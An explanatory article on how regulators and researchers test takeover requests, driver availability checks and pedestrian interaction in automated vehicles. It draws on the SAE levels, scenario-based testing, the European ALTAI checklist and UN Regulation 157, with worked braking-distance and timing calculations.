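# Testing human control and pedestrian safety in automated vehicles

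## What the tests ask of drivers, passengers and vehicles

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle with hardware and software, called an automated driving system (ADS), that can perform the whole task of driving, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. Some of these systems need a person in the driving seat to take over when they reach their limits. Others need nobody in that seat, and the vehicle carries only passengers or goods. Both kinds of vehicle share the road with pedestrians, cyclists, police officers, other drivers and anyone else outside the vehicle. These people are called external road users, and they have not chosen to deal with an automated vehicle.

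Regulators, manufacturers and researchers therefore test whether a person can safely take back control and whether the vehicle deals safely with the people around it, neither of which an ordinary brake test covers. What a pass proves depends a good deal on whether a real person took part in the test.

### Two drives

Suppose an ADS is steering, braking and monitoring the road in slow, heavy motorway traffic while the woman in the driving seat reads her messages. Some way ahead, cones close off her lane. The manufacturer designed the system for motorways in fair weather, with clear lane markings and no roadworks, so it cannot drive past the cones. It sounds a chime, shows a message and keeps driving for several more seconds, perhaps slowing down. If she looks up, takes the wheel and steers around the cones, she continues the journey as the driver. If she has fallen asleep, the car brakes to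 a stop in its lane and switches on its hazard lamps.

The roadworks in this episode lie outside the system's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. The chime and the message are a request to intervene (also called a "transition demand" or "takeover request"), which signals that the person must resume driving. The woman is the fallback user, the person who must be ready to respond to that request. The stop in the lane is a minimal risk manoeuvre, by which the vehicle brings itself to a safer state when nobody takes over or the system cannot continue.

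The edge of the operational design domain is less definite than a row of cones suggests. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering association's voluntary standard for these terms, gives the example of a motorway system that needs visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the system can use its digital map or follow the car in front, but if they stay faint for longer, it issues a request to intervene. The system therefore has to detect when it is near its limits, and a test of the request is partly a test of how well it does this.

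For example, a driverless taxi may approach a pedestrian crossing in a city while a man stands at the kerb, half turned towards the road. The ADS has to detect him, predict whether he will step out, and slow down in time. The man has to work out whether the car will stop, and he has no driver's face to look at. He may have only the car's movement to go by, or the car may have an external display, which uses lights, text or sound on the outside of a vehicle to tell others what it will do. The passenger in the back has no part in the driving.

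If the taxi encounters a situation it cannot resolve, staff elsewhere may help. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. In remote assistance of this kind, the worker supplies information or suggests a path, and the ADS still does all of the driving.

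### Who watches the road, and who steps in

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere that a typically skilled person could drive). Levels 2 to 4 matter most for the two drives above. At all three, the system steers, accelerates and brakes only within an operational design domain. The levels differ in what the human still has to do.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
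|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road? | The driver | The system | The system |
| Who is the fallback? | The driver | The fallback user | The system |
| What must the person do while the system drives? | Supervise it constantly | Stay able to answer a request to intervene | Nothing |

The motorway car is at Level 3 and the taxi at Level 4. A Level 2 car can look much like the Level 3 car from the next lane, since both stay in their lane and keep their distance without anyone steering. But the Level 2 system recognises only some hazards, and the driver has to catch the rest. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide to the SAE standard, says that a person who is "expected to pay attention" is "still driving".

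A Level 2 reminder to pay attention differs from a request to intervene, even if both arrive as a chime and a flashing icon. The reminder is for a driver who has stopped doing a job that was always hers, whereas the request gives a new job to someone who was allowed to look away. Some Level 2 cars also brake to a standstill if the driver ignores the reminder, which makes the two seem even more alike, but they need different tests. For the reminder, a tester needs to check whether the car notices that its driver has stopped watching. For the request, the tester needs to check whether a person who was not watching gets enough time and information to drive safely. UN Regulation 157 sets figures for that time for motorway systems.

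SAE International compares the fallback user to someone who responds to a fire alarm without having monitored it all day. The standard calls this being receptive, and Level 3 requires only this of the fallback user. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, a receptive user should also feel it and take over, even if the system has not issued a request.

A Level 4 car may also prompt the person in the driving seat to take the wheel, for instance where the motorway ends. SAE International does not count this as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on the person responding. If the occupant sleeps through the prompt, the ADS must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. The standard does not require this of Level 3 systems. Some can pull onto a clear hard shoulder by themselves, but they need not be able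 to do so in every case. If the fallback user never responds, the car may have a "failure mitigation strategy" that stops it in its path, which the standard treats as a function of the vehicle rather than the ADS. The term "minimal risk manoeuvre" covers both kinds of stop and is more useful for testing, because the driver behind has to cope with a stationary car in either case.

SAE International states that no complete set of tests can establish a vehicle's level of automation, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the system to do and what role it gave the user. A Level 3 system remains Level 3 when its fallback user falls asleep, and that person is still formally the fallback user. The label therefore includes an assumption that a qualified and receptive person is present, and only observation of real people can show how often that is true.

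The taxonomy also barely covers pedestrians, who are not among its five kinds of user (driver, passenger, fallback user, dispatcher and remote assistant). They come in only through the driving task, which includes detecting and responding to whatever is on the road, as well as signalling, sounding the horn and gesturing. A system that performs the whole task therefore takes on that communication too.

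### From a sentence to a test

Manufacturers could gather evidence for earlier driver-assistance systems by driving a great many kilometres. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2020) explains that this stops working at Level 3 and above because the distance needed becomes impossibly large. The main alternative is scenario-based testing, in which testers describe the traffic events that matter, group them into a manageable number of classes, and derive tests from each class, so they don't have to wait for the events to occur.

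A scenario is a described sequence of traffic events used as a test. Scenarios are usually written at three levels of detail, which come from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018). A functional scenario is written in words, so that experts can discuss it and think up variants. A logical scenario replaces the words with measurable quantities and gives each a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every quantity, and only then can it be run. In the paper's example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend. The logical version gives ranges for lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, and requires the truck to be ahead of the car.

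The same steps work for a scenario with a pedestrian. The functional scenario might read: "On a straight city street, a pedestrian crosses from behind a parked van, in front of the automated vehicle." The ranges and values below are illustrative and are not taken from any regulation.

| Quantity | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed as it nears the van | 20 to 50 km/h | 50 km/h |
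| Pedestrian's speed | 3 to 8 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Sideways gap between the van and the car's path | 0.5 to 2 m | 1 m |
| Car's distance from the crossing line when the pedestrian comes into view | 10 to 40 m | 20 m |
| Light | Day or night | Day |

Neurohr and colleagues define a test case as a scenario together with criteria for passing and failing, so this scenario still needs a criterion. The obvious one is that the car must not touch the pedestrian. Suppose the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From 50 km/h, it travels about 7 metres before braking and another 12 while braking, and stops about a metre short of the pedestrian. The time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, was 1.4 seconds when the pedestrian appeared.

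If the pedestrian appears at 15 metres instead of 20, which is well inside the logical range, the same car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. A quicker reaction could still prevent the collision, but braking takes 12 of the 15 metres, so the system would have to react in about a fifth of a second instead of half a second. Slowing down before reaching the van leaves far more room, because at 30 km/h the car stops in under 9 metres, even with the half-second reaction. The approach speed therefore depends partly on the system under test as well as on the tester, and a tester who forces the car to arrive at 50 km/h can't find out whether it would have slowed down by itself.

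The example also shows how important the choice of values is. Five values for each of the four numerical quantities, in daylight and at night, make 1,250 concrete scenarios, still with gaps between them. Neurohr and colleagues point out that testers often assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in the scenario changes the result only slightly. This is reasonable for braking distances, but much less so for the machine-learning software that recognises pedestrians, because a minor change in the image can cause errors. The number of samples needed is a matter for the safety case, the structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

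### Simulation, test track and public road

Testers can run a scenario on a computer, on a closed track or in ordinary traffic. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations considers that each method has strengths and weaknesses, and that some scenarios suit one method better than another. The forum's work informs DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022), a report from the French transport ministry.

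Simulation is the only practical way to run all 1,250 versions of the parked van, including those that end in a collision. It can show where in the ranges problems start, but it cannot reveal a danger that nobody modelled. If low sun never affects the virtual camera, no number of runs will expose a system that low sun blinds. "Simulation" can also mean a driving simulator, in which a real person sits in a mock-up car and responds to a request to intervene. This provides evidence about people but little about the sensors of any actual vehicle.

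On a test track the sensors, brakes and tyres are real. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual equipment, which includes satellite-aided instruments that locate the car to within a centimetre, and standardised dummies of pedestrians and cyclists on low self-driving platforms that the car can run over without harm. A team can use these to repeat the concrete scenario almost exactly. But because the dummies are standardised, a manufacturer could tune its system to them and still have one that copes badly with people in other clothes. The paper warns that excellent track results would then bring little safety in real traffic. Track tests therefore also need evidence that the dummies resemble people in the ways that affect what the sensors detect.

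On public roads, automated vehicles meet real pedestrians, who hesitate, wave cars on and change their minds. Road testing can also reveal situations that no one thought to include in a test plan. But a tester cannot ask a passer-by to step out 15 metres in front of a moving car, and may wait a very long time for it to happen by chance. If it does happen, the tester cannot repeat the event with one variable changed. A long period on the road without incident is therefore decent evidence that a vehicle handles common situations, but weak evidence that it handles rare ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

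### The car, the person, and the result

A test may measure what the vehicle does. In the motorway example, it could record whether the car issued its request before the roadworks and kept to its lane while it waited. In the taxi example, it could record whether the taxi detected the man at the kerb and how early it braked.

A test may measure how a person responds. For a fallback user, the common measure is takeover time, which runs from the request to intervene to the user's first deliberate control input. For a pedestrian, it might be when they step off the kerb or whether they understood the external display.

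A test may instead measure what the driver and car achieve together, such as how close the car came to the pedestrian. Another joint measure is takeover quality, or how safely the driver controls the car after taking over. Researchers judge it by measures such as lane position, braking and closest approach.

These measures can give conflicting results. A car may issue its request in good time, and the driver may take the wheel within two seconds but swerve into a motorcyclist. The request and the takeover time would both score well despite the crash. The opposite case, in which the vehicle fails but nobody is hit, is easier to miss. If a taxi drives past a wary pedestrian waiting at the kerb without ever detecting him, a test that checks only for contact records a pass.

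The choice of measure also determines whether a driving robot, a device that turns the wheel and works the pedals to a fixed programme, can replace the person in a test. A robot works well for checking whether the ADS gives up control when somebody steers. In a test of the minimal risk manoeuvre, it only has to do nothing, because the test checks how the car behaves when the driver does not respond. It cannot show how long a person who was reading takes to look up and understand what is wrong, and SAE International explicitly excludes such devices from its definition of a driver.

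Pedestrian tests can also use a dummy when the script fixes the pedestrian's movements and the question is whether the car detects the dummy and brakes. Tests of whether pedestrians misread a display or lose their nerve halfway across need human participants, as do tests of whether a frightened passenger, alone in a driverless taxi, would find the emergency stop.

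## The European checklist for human agency and oversight, applied to vehicles

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a general European checklist for AI systems that partly overlaps with these tests. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), an independent body that the European Commission set up in 2018, wrote the list. Developers use it to assess their own systems against seven requirements, including safety, privacy and fairness. The first is human agency and oversight. Agency here means that people can make their own informed decisions when they use an AI system or when it affects them. Oversight means that people can supervise the system and intervene.

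The questions on agency cover whether people could mistake the system for a human, rely on it too much, or become attached to it. The questions on oversight cover who supervises the system, whether those people have been trained, and whether there is a stop button. Many of the questions begin "Did you", which limits what the answers can prove. A manufacturer can truthfully say that its driverless taxi has a stop button even if no passenger can find it. AI HLEG does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements. A completed list shows what the developer considered, but tests are needed to show whether the resulting measures work.

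### Who oversees a car

Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) applied the whole list to vehicles in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They considered people inside the vehicle separately from road users outside it, because the two groups can want different things from the same car.

The list distinguishes three forms of oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human "on the loop" can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's overall activity and decides whether and when to use it. Fernández Llorca and Gómez place the driver of a Level 1 or 2 car in the loop and the fallback user of a Level 3 car on the loop. They place passengers at Levels 4 and 5 "out of the loop", a category from research on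 human-machine interaction that is not on the list. They place no one in command, although a passenger who chooses the destination, asks for a stop or refuses to get in arguably has some of that role.

They also suggest that a pedestrian can be on the loop. Someone who steps into the road away from a crossing forces the car to brake or steer, and so intervenes directly in its decisions. This stretches the term, since the pedestrian is not monitoring anything and may not know that the car is automated. But there is a real conflict between pedestrians and passengers. If people learn that automated cars always stop, they can step out whenever they like, and the passengers may hardly get anywhere. A car that yields to everyone would do well on a pedestrian test but leave its passengers with little control over their journey.

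Fernández Llorca and Gómez also doubt that the Level 3 role works as SAE International describes it. They argue that being receptive is not enough in practice, because a fallback user must pay attention almost constantly to respond to failures in time. Experiments can test this claim by measuring how people perform when they take over.

They judged the maturity of this requirement to be mixed. Interfaces for drivers and passengers were a well-known research topic, but few studies had looked at whether those interfaces support agency or oversight. Research on interaction with people outside the car was much less mature. They also listed the lack of any scenarios for assessing agency and oversight as a weakness of existing safety tests.

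### Four questions turned into tests

Some of the questions convert into tests fairly easily. The list contains no scenarios or pass limits, so those in the table are illustrative.

| Question on the list | Scenario | Measure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a stop button or a safe way to abort? | A first-time passenger in a driverless taxi is told to imagine feeling ill and needing to get out | Time until the passenger uses the control, and where the taxi stops | All 60 passengers use it within 15 seconds, and the taxi never stops on a junction, crossing or tram line |
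| Could people confuse the system with a human? | A Level 3 car drives itself up to a crossing while the person in the driving seat reads | Pedestrians' answers to "Who was driving?" | At least 54 of 60 pedestrians answer correctly |
| Have the overseers had training? | New owners, after the dealer's usual introduction, use a simulator that pauses in different driving modes | Answers to "Whose job is it to watch the road now?" | No owner says "the car's" when it is the owner's |
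| Can the developer detect and respond to adverse effects? | On a test track, an actor starts to cross and steps back because the taxi creeps forward | Whether the developer's staff find the event in the taxi's records and act on it | They find all 20 staged events within a day and propose a correction for each |

Testing more participants lets the tester rule out lower failure rates. If none of 60 passengers fails, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 5%. If none of 20 fails, the limit is about 14%. Both figures assume that the participants resemble the people who will use the taxi, so a sample of young engineers would be unsuitable.

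The stop-button test needs two measures because the question includes the word "safely". A time limit alone would favour a taxi that stops at once on a tram line over one that drives another 100 metres to a lay-by.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez say that the confusion this question asks about can arise with vehicles only in remote driving, where a person controls the vehicle from elsewhere. That seems too narrow. In a Level 3 car, a pedestrian may try to catch the eye of the person behind the wheel and take her glance as permission to cross, although she isn't driving and may not have seen the pedestrian.

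In the test of adverse effects, the developer's staff may find nothing unusual in the taxi's records if the taxi never detected the actor. The tester therefore needs separate cameras on the track to count the events that the taxi missed.

### The list tried out on an emergency brake

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the list to SMIRK, a driver-assistance research prototype they were building to brake for pedestrians. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image, and the system brakes if the network recognises a pedestrian. They classify SMIRK as SAE Level 2, but the SAE levels describe sustained driving, and a brake that acts only in emergencies would normally count as a Level 0 safety aid.

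The team of researchers, students and industry engineers answered the questions on behalf of an imaginary supplier, "Company X". They found most of the questions on agency and oversight applicable. They set aside those about confusing the system with a human, because a driver deals with the car as a whole and the carmaker combines messages from dozens of subsystems into one interface. They also set aside those about simulated social interaction, attachment, addiction and manipulation, because an emergency brake should offer no social interaction.

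The second exclusion is easy to accept. The first is reasonable for a supplier, but it only passes the question to the carmaker, and if the carmaker leaves it to suppliers, nobody will answer it. Borg and colleagues recommend putting the questions about direct interaction with people in a separate part of the list. That would help only if someone is responsible for answering them for the finished car.

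The stop-button question applied, but SMIRK has no procedure for aborting its split-second decisions, so the team concluded that Company X's developers needed proper training in oversight. The team called the oversight "on the loop" because SMIRK brakes without the driver's approval, whereas Fernández Llorca and Gómez put Level 2 drivers "in the loop". Both descriptions are defensible, since the first applies to a single braking decision and the second to the whole drive. A tester therefore can't tell from the label alone what the driver should be able to do.

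The trial is most informative about over-reliance. As a safeguard, the team proposed telling the driver whether SMIRK was within its operational design domain, perhaps with a dashboard light. Their hazard analysis rated braking for a nonexistent pedestrian as more dangerous than missing a real one, since a driver can still brake after a miss but may not be able to prevent a rear-end collision after a false alarm. This ranking assumes that the driver is watching. If drivers come to trust SMIRK and watch less, missed pedestrians become much more dangerous, and the ranking could reverse. The assessment was a desk exercise without drivers or pedestrians, so it could not test that assumption.

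### Over-reliance and the feeling of control

Over-reliance is hard to test because no single action amounts to it. Reading a message is permitted in a Level 3 car but dangerous in a Level 2 car. Whether someone relies too much depends on how reliable the system is in that situation, which the person usually doesn't know. Over-reliance also tends to develop over months of uneventful driving, while a typical experiment lasts an hour or so and the participants know someone is watching them.

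A tester could lend people a Level 2 car for three months, then bring them to a test track and stage a hazard that the car is known to miss. The tester would compare the share who brake in time with the share among drivers who have never used the system. This would be a decent test of one consequence of over-reliance, but it would be slow, and a software update during the three months could change the system people had learned to rely on.

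Fernández Llorca and Gómez define the sense of agency as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. They cite several studies in which this feeling falls as automation increases. People who want more control than a car gives them may refuse to use it, while people who feel uninvolved may disengage and struggle to resume driving.

Researchers usually measure the sense of agency with a questionnaire after the event, which depends on memory and personal judgement. Another method relies on the fact that a sensation feels weaker when people produce it themselves, but this doesn't suit continuous activities such as steering. A third relies on the fact that the delay between an action and its effect seems shorter to people who feel responsible for the effect, but the measurements are noisy. Attempts to measure the sense of agency from brain activity have had limited use so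 far.

People can feel in control when they are not, so even a perfect measurement of that feeling could not determine whether a vehicle should pass. Fernández Llorca and Gómez mention placebo buttons at pedestrian crossings, which do not affect the lights but reportedly discourage people from crossing improperly. A taxi with a dummy stop button could pass a test that measured only the feeling of control.

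An online study at Uppsala University examined what 206 licensed drivers want from a car. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano, 2025) reports the first results, and *Information vs situation* (2025) contains the full analysis. The participants looked at still images and read a short narrative, imagining themselves in the driving seat. In one scenario, another car cut in on a busy motorway and the automated car made an emergency stop. In the other, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school came into view.

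Half of the participants saw a simple display with navigation and speed. The other half also saw the information the car was processing and the action it recommended. After each of the three scenes in a scenario, participants chose what they would do. The researchers scored these choices from 0, for taking over the driving, to 3, for an activity such as checking a phone.

The extra information changed how much autonomy people granted in only one of the six scenes, the unexplained slowing on the suburban street. The effect size there was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. This means that a randomly chosen person from the better-informed group would grant more autonomy than one from the other group about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

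The situation mattered far more. Participants granted less autonomy on the motorway than in the suburb at every stage, with effect sizes between 0.53 and 0.95 in comparisons of each person's own answers. The gap appeared in the first scene, before anything had gone wrong, so the near-collision cannot explain all of it. But because the motorway was busy and the suburban street was empty, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap was due to traffic and how much to speed or road type.

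Information had a somewhat wider effect on trust, slightly raising average trust on the motorway (0.17) and raising trust during the unexplained slowing in the suburb (0.21). People's trust ratings were fairly consistent between the two settings (a correlation of 0.62), but the autonomy they granted was less so (0.34). Asking people whether they trust automated cars in general is therefore a poor guide to when they would hand over the driving.

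The study asked people to imagine what they would do, a common weakness that the paper acknowledges. A further problem for the checklist is that the car behaved sensibly in every scene, so a participant who trusted it completely was never wrong. The results show that a fuller display can raise trust, but not whether it helps people notice when they should trust the car less. A carmaker could not use them to show that its display prevents over-reliance.

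### Control beyond the driving seat

All of these tests check whether the person in the car or in front of it has control. Advocates of "meaningful human control" take a broader view, in which people should be able to influence an automated system so that its behaviour fits human intentions and someone remains accountable for it. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, extend this to regulators and other stakeholders as well as drivers. Designers also belong in this group, since they decide how the car behaves before anyone sits in it. One condition for meaningful human control, known as tracing, is that it must be possible to identify people with the ability and knowledge to exert control.

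The argument for this wider view is strongest when the driver has little control. Calvert and Zgonnikov held a workshop with 11 experts from research, industry and government, who agreed that expecting a Level 3 user to intervene when necessary is unrealistic and potentially dangerous. If they are right, training users better won't be enough, and the people who designed and approved the system are accountable for the gap between what users are expected to do and what they can do. However, this was a small, invited group, and the paper reports their consensus without new measurements of drivers.

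The main objection is that control of this kind is hard to test. Traffic scenarios do not include regulators, and there is no unit for measuring how meaningful control is. The workshop participants complained that the law lacks clear guidance on how to build meaningful human control into a system or assess it. They proposed measures including repeated assessment of drivers and safety certification that continues after each software update.

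An approval authority could test parts of the idea by planting a known fault in a trial version of an update and checking whether its own reviewers find it, who can block the release, and how long that takes. A pass would be useful, but it would show only that these people can stop one bad update, not that humans remain in control.

European law also applies human oversight requirements to vehicles indirectly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes being aware of over-reliance and being able to stop the system. But Article 2 exempts vehicles under EU type-approval law from most of the Act's direct duties. Article 109 requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles under the EU's general vehicle safety regulation. The Joint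 Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a policy brief written while the Act was still a proposal, said that future vehicle rules were expected to be consistent with it. Taking the requirements into account is a weaker obligation than being consistent with them, and it leaves the Commission to decide what oversight means in a car without a driver.

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For carmakers, the Commission's vehicle rules matter more than those dates, because Article 14 creates no test for a car until the Commission writes one into its vehicle approval rules. The Commission adopted its first approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, two years before the Act.

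## UN Regulation 157: the request to intervene on the motorway

International rules for Level 3 cars are older than the Commission's rules for fully automated ones. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers the automated lane keeping system, which steers, accelerates and brakes on a motorway while the person in the driving seat does something else. The original version came into force in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited the system's use to traffic jams. An amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

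The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It must still avoid cars that cut in and people who stray onto the road, but much of the regulation concerns the handover to the driver. A carmaker applies to a national approval authority, and a specialist test organisation performs or witnesses the tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists 59 parties that apply the regulation. The entry also records a 2025 supplement that restricts some lane changes and revises the wording on engine starts. The timings below come from the 2023 version.

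### From the first signal to a standstill

The regulation distinguishes between planned and unplanned events that trigger a request. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the exit where the driver will leave the motorway. The car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance and a load falling off a lorry. For these, and for any fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

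The request begins with a visual signal, which includes a picture of hands on a steering wheel, together with a sound, a vibration or both. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the film must stop, but this rule does not cover phones or books. Within 4 seconds, the signal must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. The car keeps driving throughout and may slow down, but it should not normally stop unless traffic or an obstacle requires it.

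If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, though it may begin immediately after a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lamps and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, although it may briefly brake harder to rouse the driver. It must stop in the safest place it can reach. This may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes, and is otherwise the lane it is already in. The driver can still take over at any point before the car stops. Once it has stopped, the system switches off and cannot be used again until the next engine start. The car stays where it is until somebody drives it away.

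At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres every second. If it holds that speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at the 4 m/s² limit, the sequence looks like this:

| Time since the request began | Distance covered | What happens if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | First signal |
| 4 s | 144 m | Latest moment for the stronger signal |
| 10 s | 361 m | Earliest start of the minimal risk manoeuvre |
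| 19 s | 524 m | Standstill, after 163 m and 9 s of braking |

A request for a planned exit therefore has to begin more than half a kilometre before the exit, and earlier if the car brakes gently. At 2 m/s², braking alone would take 326 metres and 18 seconds. The car can make the request this early because it can find the exit on a map.

For a car travelling at 130 km/h, the regulation requires a forward sensor range of at least 150 metres, a distance the car covers in just over 4 seconds. If the sensors first detect a blocked lane at 150 metres, the car must start to brake almost at once, while the request to intervene is still running. Steady braking at 4.3 m/s² would stop it just in time. The regulation requires the system to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. The car must therefore keep driving safely during the 10 seconds after the request, but the driver is not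 guaranteed 10 seconds before the car reaches a hazard.

### Taking over by steering, braking or switching off

When there is no request to intervene, the driver can switch the system off with the control that switched it on. The carmaker must protect this control against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press. It must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when switching the system off, for example by placing the control on the steering wheel.

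The driver can also take over by steering. Steering overrides the system when the force on the wheel and its duration exceed a threshold, which the carmaker must justify to the test organisation. The threshold must depend on whether the driver is attentive, which means looking mainly at the road, looking in the mirrors or turning their head towards the driving task. If the driver is holding the wheel while steering, the system switches off.

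Braking works differently because a startled driver may brake hard while still holding a phone in both hands. If the driver brakes harder than the system, the car follows the driver's braking. The system switches off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Otherwise it continues to steer and issues a request to intervene. The accelerator works much the same way, except that pressing it must not make the system break the regulation's other rules.

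Taking over becomes easier once a request to intervene has begun. The driver only needs to take hold of the wheel, and the system switches off if it confirms that the driver is attentive. It must not then fall back automatically to a Level 2 function that keeps steering or holding speed, as the driver might think the car was still in control. Emergency braking stays available.

The weakness is that a person can hold the wheel and look ahead without yet understanding the situation. In the case of the car that detects a blocked lane at 150 metres and brakes steadily at 4.3 m/s², a driver who takes the wheel after 3 seconds is about 60 metres from the obstacle and still travelling at about 83 km/h. A quick takeover could then be more dangerous than no takeover, because the system switches off and the driver has to continue the braking.

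The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules contain two exceptions. The car may weaken or block a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. Both exceptions are sensible when the car has assessed the danger correctly. Thorough testing would also cover errors in that assessment, for instance when a driver swerves to avoid something the sensors have missed.

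### How the car judges that the driver is available

The car first checks that there is a driver in place to take over. It must issue a request to intervene if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

The car must also check that the person in the seat is available. The regulation treats a driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown otherwise within the last 30 seconds. Examples include blinking, eye closure, deliberate head or body movement, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. When the car no longer has two such signs, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must issue a request to intervene.

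Together, these periods may leave the car without a working fallback user for most of a minute. Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after the car has registered two signs of availability. The car may take 30 seconds to detect that the driver is unavailable, warn for another 15, and then wait at least 10 more before it starts the minimal risk manoeuvre. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers almost 2 kilometres. The car is still driving itself throughout, so the delay need not lead to a crash, and a carmaker may set shorter periods for the first two steps.

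The availability check is also much less demanding than the check for attentiveness. A person absorbed in a novel blinks and moves their head, so they count as available, as they should at Level 3. These signs suggest that the person is awake, but they are weak evidence of how quickly that person could understand a motorway scene. Someone drunk or feverish may also blink and fidget. The carmaker must support its choice of signs with documented evidence, which the test organisation assesses, but the regulation sets no maximum error rate for the detector.

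### What the approval tests check

For these functions, the regulation lists requirements for the authority to verify during the track and road tests, but it does not prescribe a test procedure for each one. The authority chooses the speeds and other values and records them so that someone else can repeat the test. The car passes if it meets the requirement. Testers may create a fault or bring the car to the edge of its operational design domain.

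The setups below are examples that would meet these rules, and the pass conditions follow the United Nations text.

| Function | Setup | Driver's role | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered request | Test track, at the system's top speed; testers trigger a fault that is not severe | Sits belted and awake, and does nothing | Immediate request, stronger signal within 4 s, minimal risk manoeuvre after 10 s or more, hazard lamps, standstill |
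| Missing driver | Test track, low speed | Unbuckles the belt or, in another run, leaves the seat for over a second | The car issues a request |
| Sleeping driver | Test track | Closes their eyes and keeps still | A warning as soon as the car lacks two signs from the last 30 s, then a request within 15 s |
| Takeover by steering | Public motorway | Holds the wheel and steers beyond the threshold | The system yields, switches off and signals that it has done so |
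| Braking with hands off the wheel | Test track | Brakes harder than the car | The car follows the braking, keeps steering and issues a request |
| Accidental switching off | Test track | Brushes against the off switch | The system stays on |

The public road test must include overrides by steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Testers must also try to turn the system on in a city and on an unsuitable stretch of motorway, where it should not activate. The test lasts at least 5 hours in heavy congestion, plus another 10 hours in free-flowing traffic if the system works in those conditions. Alternatively, testers may stop after 16 hours if they have covered all the mandatory scenarios.

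The regulation only recommends that the road test include several typical reasons for a request, such as roadworks, tunnels, toll stations and the end of the motorway. If none of them occurs during the test, the carmaker may supply its own results or documents instead. The authority must still verify planned and unplanned requests at some point in the test programme, but a car can be approved without an official tester having watched it approach real roadworks. The fault tests are also limited, since the authority must simulate a fault in at least one unit but must not test several simultaneous failures.

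The driver in these tests can be a professional who knows what is about to happen. The regulation does not require a sample of ordinary drivers, let alone people who have been reading for half an hour. A pass is good evidence that the car signals on time, hands over control in response to the right inputs and stops when nobody responds. The regulation requires the request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but the carmaker can demonstrate this with documents, without a trial in which real users take over.

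### A fixed minimum time

The regulation sets the earliest moment at which the car may stop waiting for the driver. People disagree about whether the law should also guarantee drivers a minimum number of seconds. A fixed number would be easy to apply, because carmakers could design to it, testers could time it, and courts could compare it with the car's records. Cars with these systems must store the time and cause of each request, how the driver took over, and the start of any minimal risk manoeuvre. However, the recorded times need only be accurate to within one second, so they may not settle a case in which the driver took over at about the tenth second.

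Drivers differ in how long they need to take back control. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite on-road research in which drivers could take at least 15 seconds to watch the road ahead as much as in normal driving. A driver may therefore take the wheel well within 10 seconds but not yet be watching the road as much as usual. Someone with stiff hands or poor hearing may need longer even to take the wheel. Carmakers could also treat a legal minimum as a target and give every driver exactly the required time.

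Raising the minimum to 15 seconds would add 181 metres to the distance the car travels at 130 km/h before the time runs out. For a planned exit, the car only has to issue the request earlier. If the sensors can't see an obstacle until it is 150 metres away, the car can give the driver the extra time only by slowing down or by stopping and waiting.

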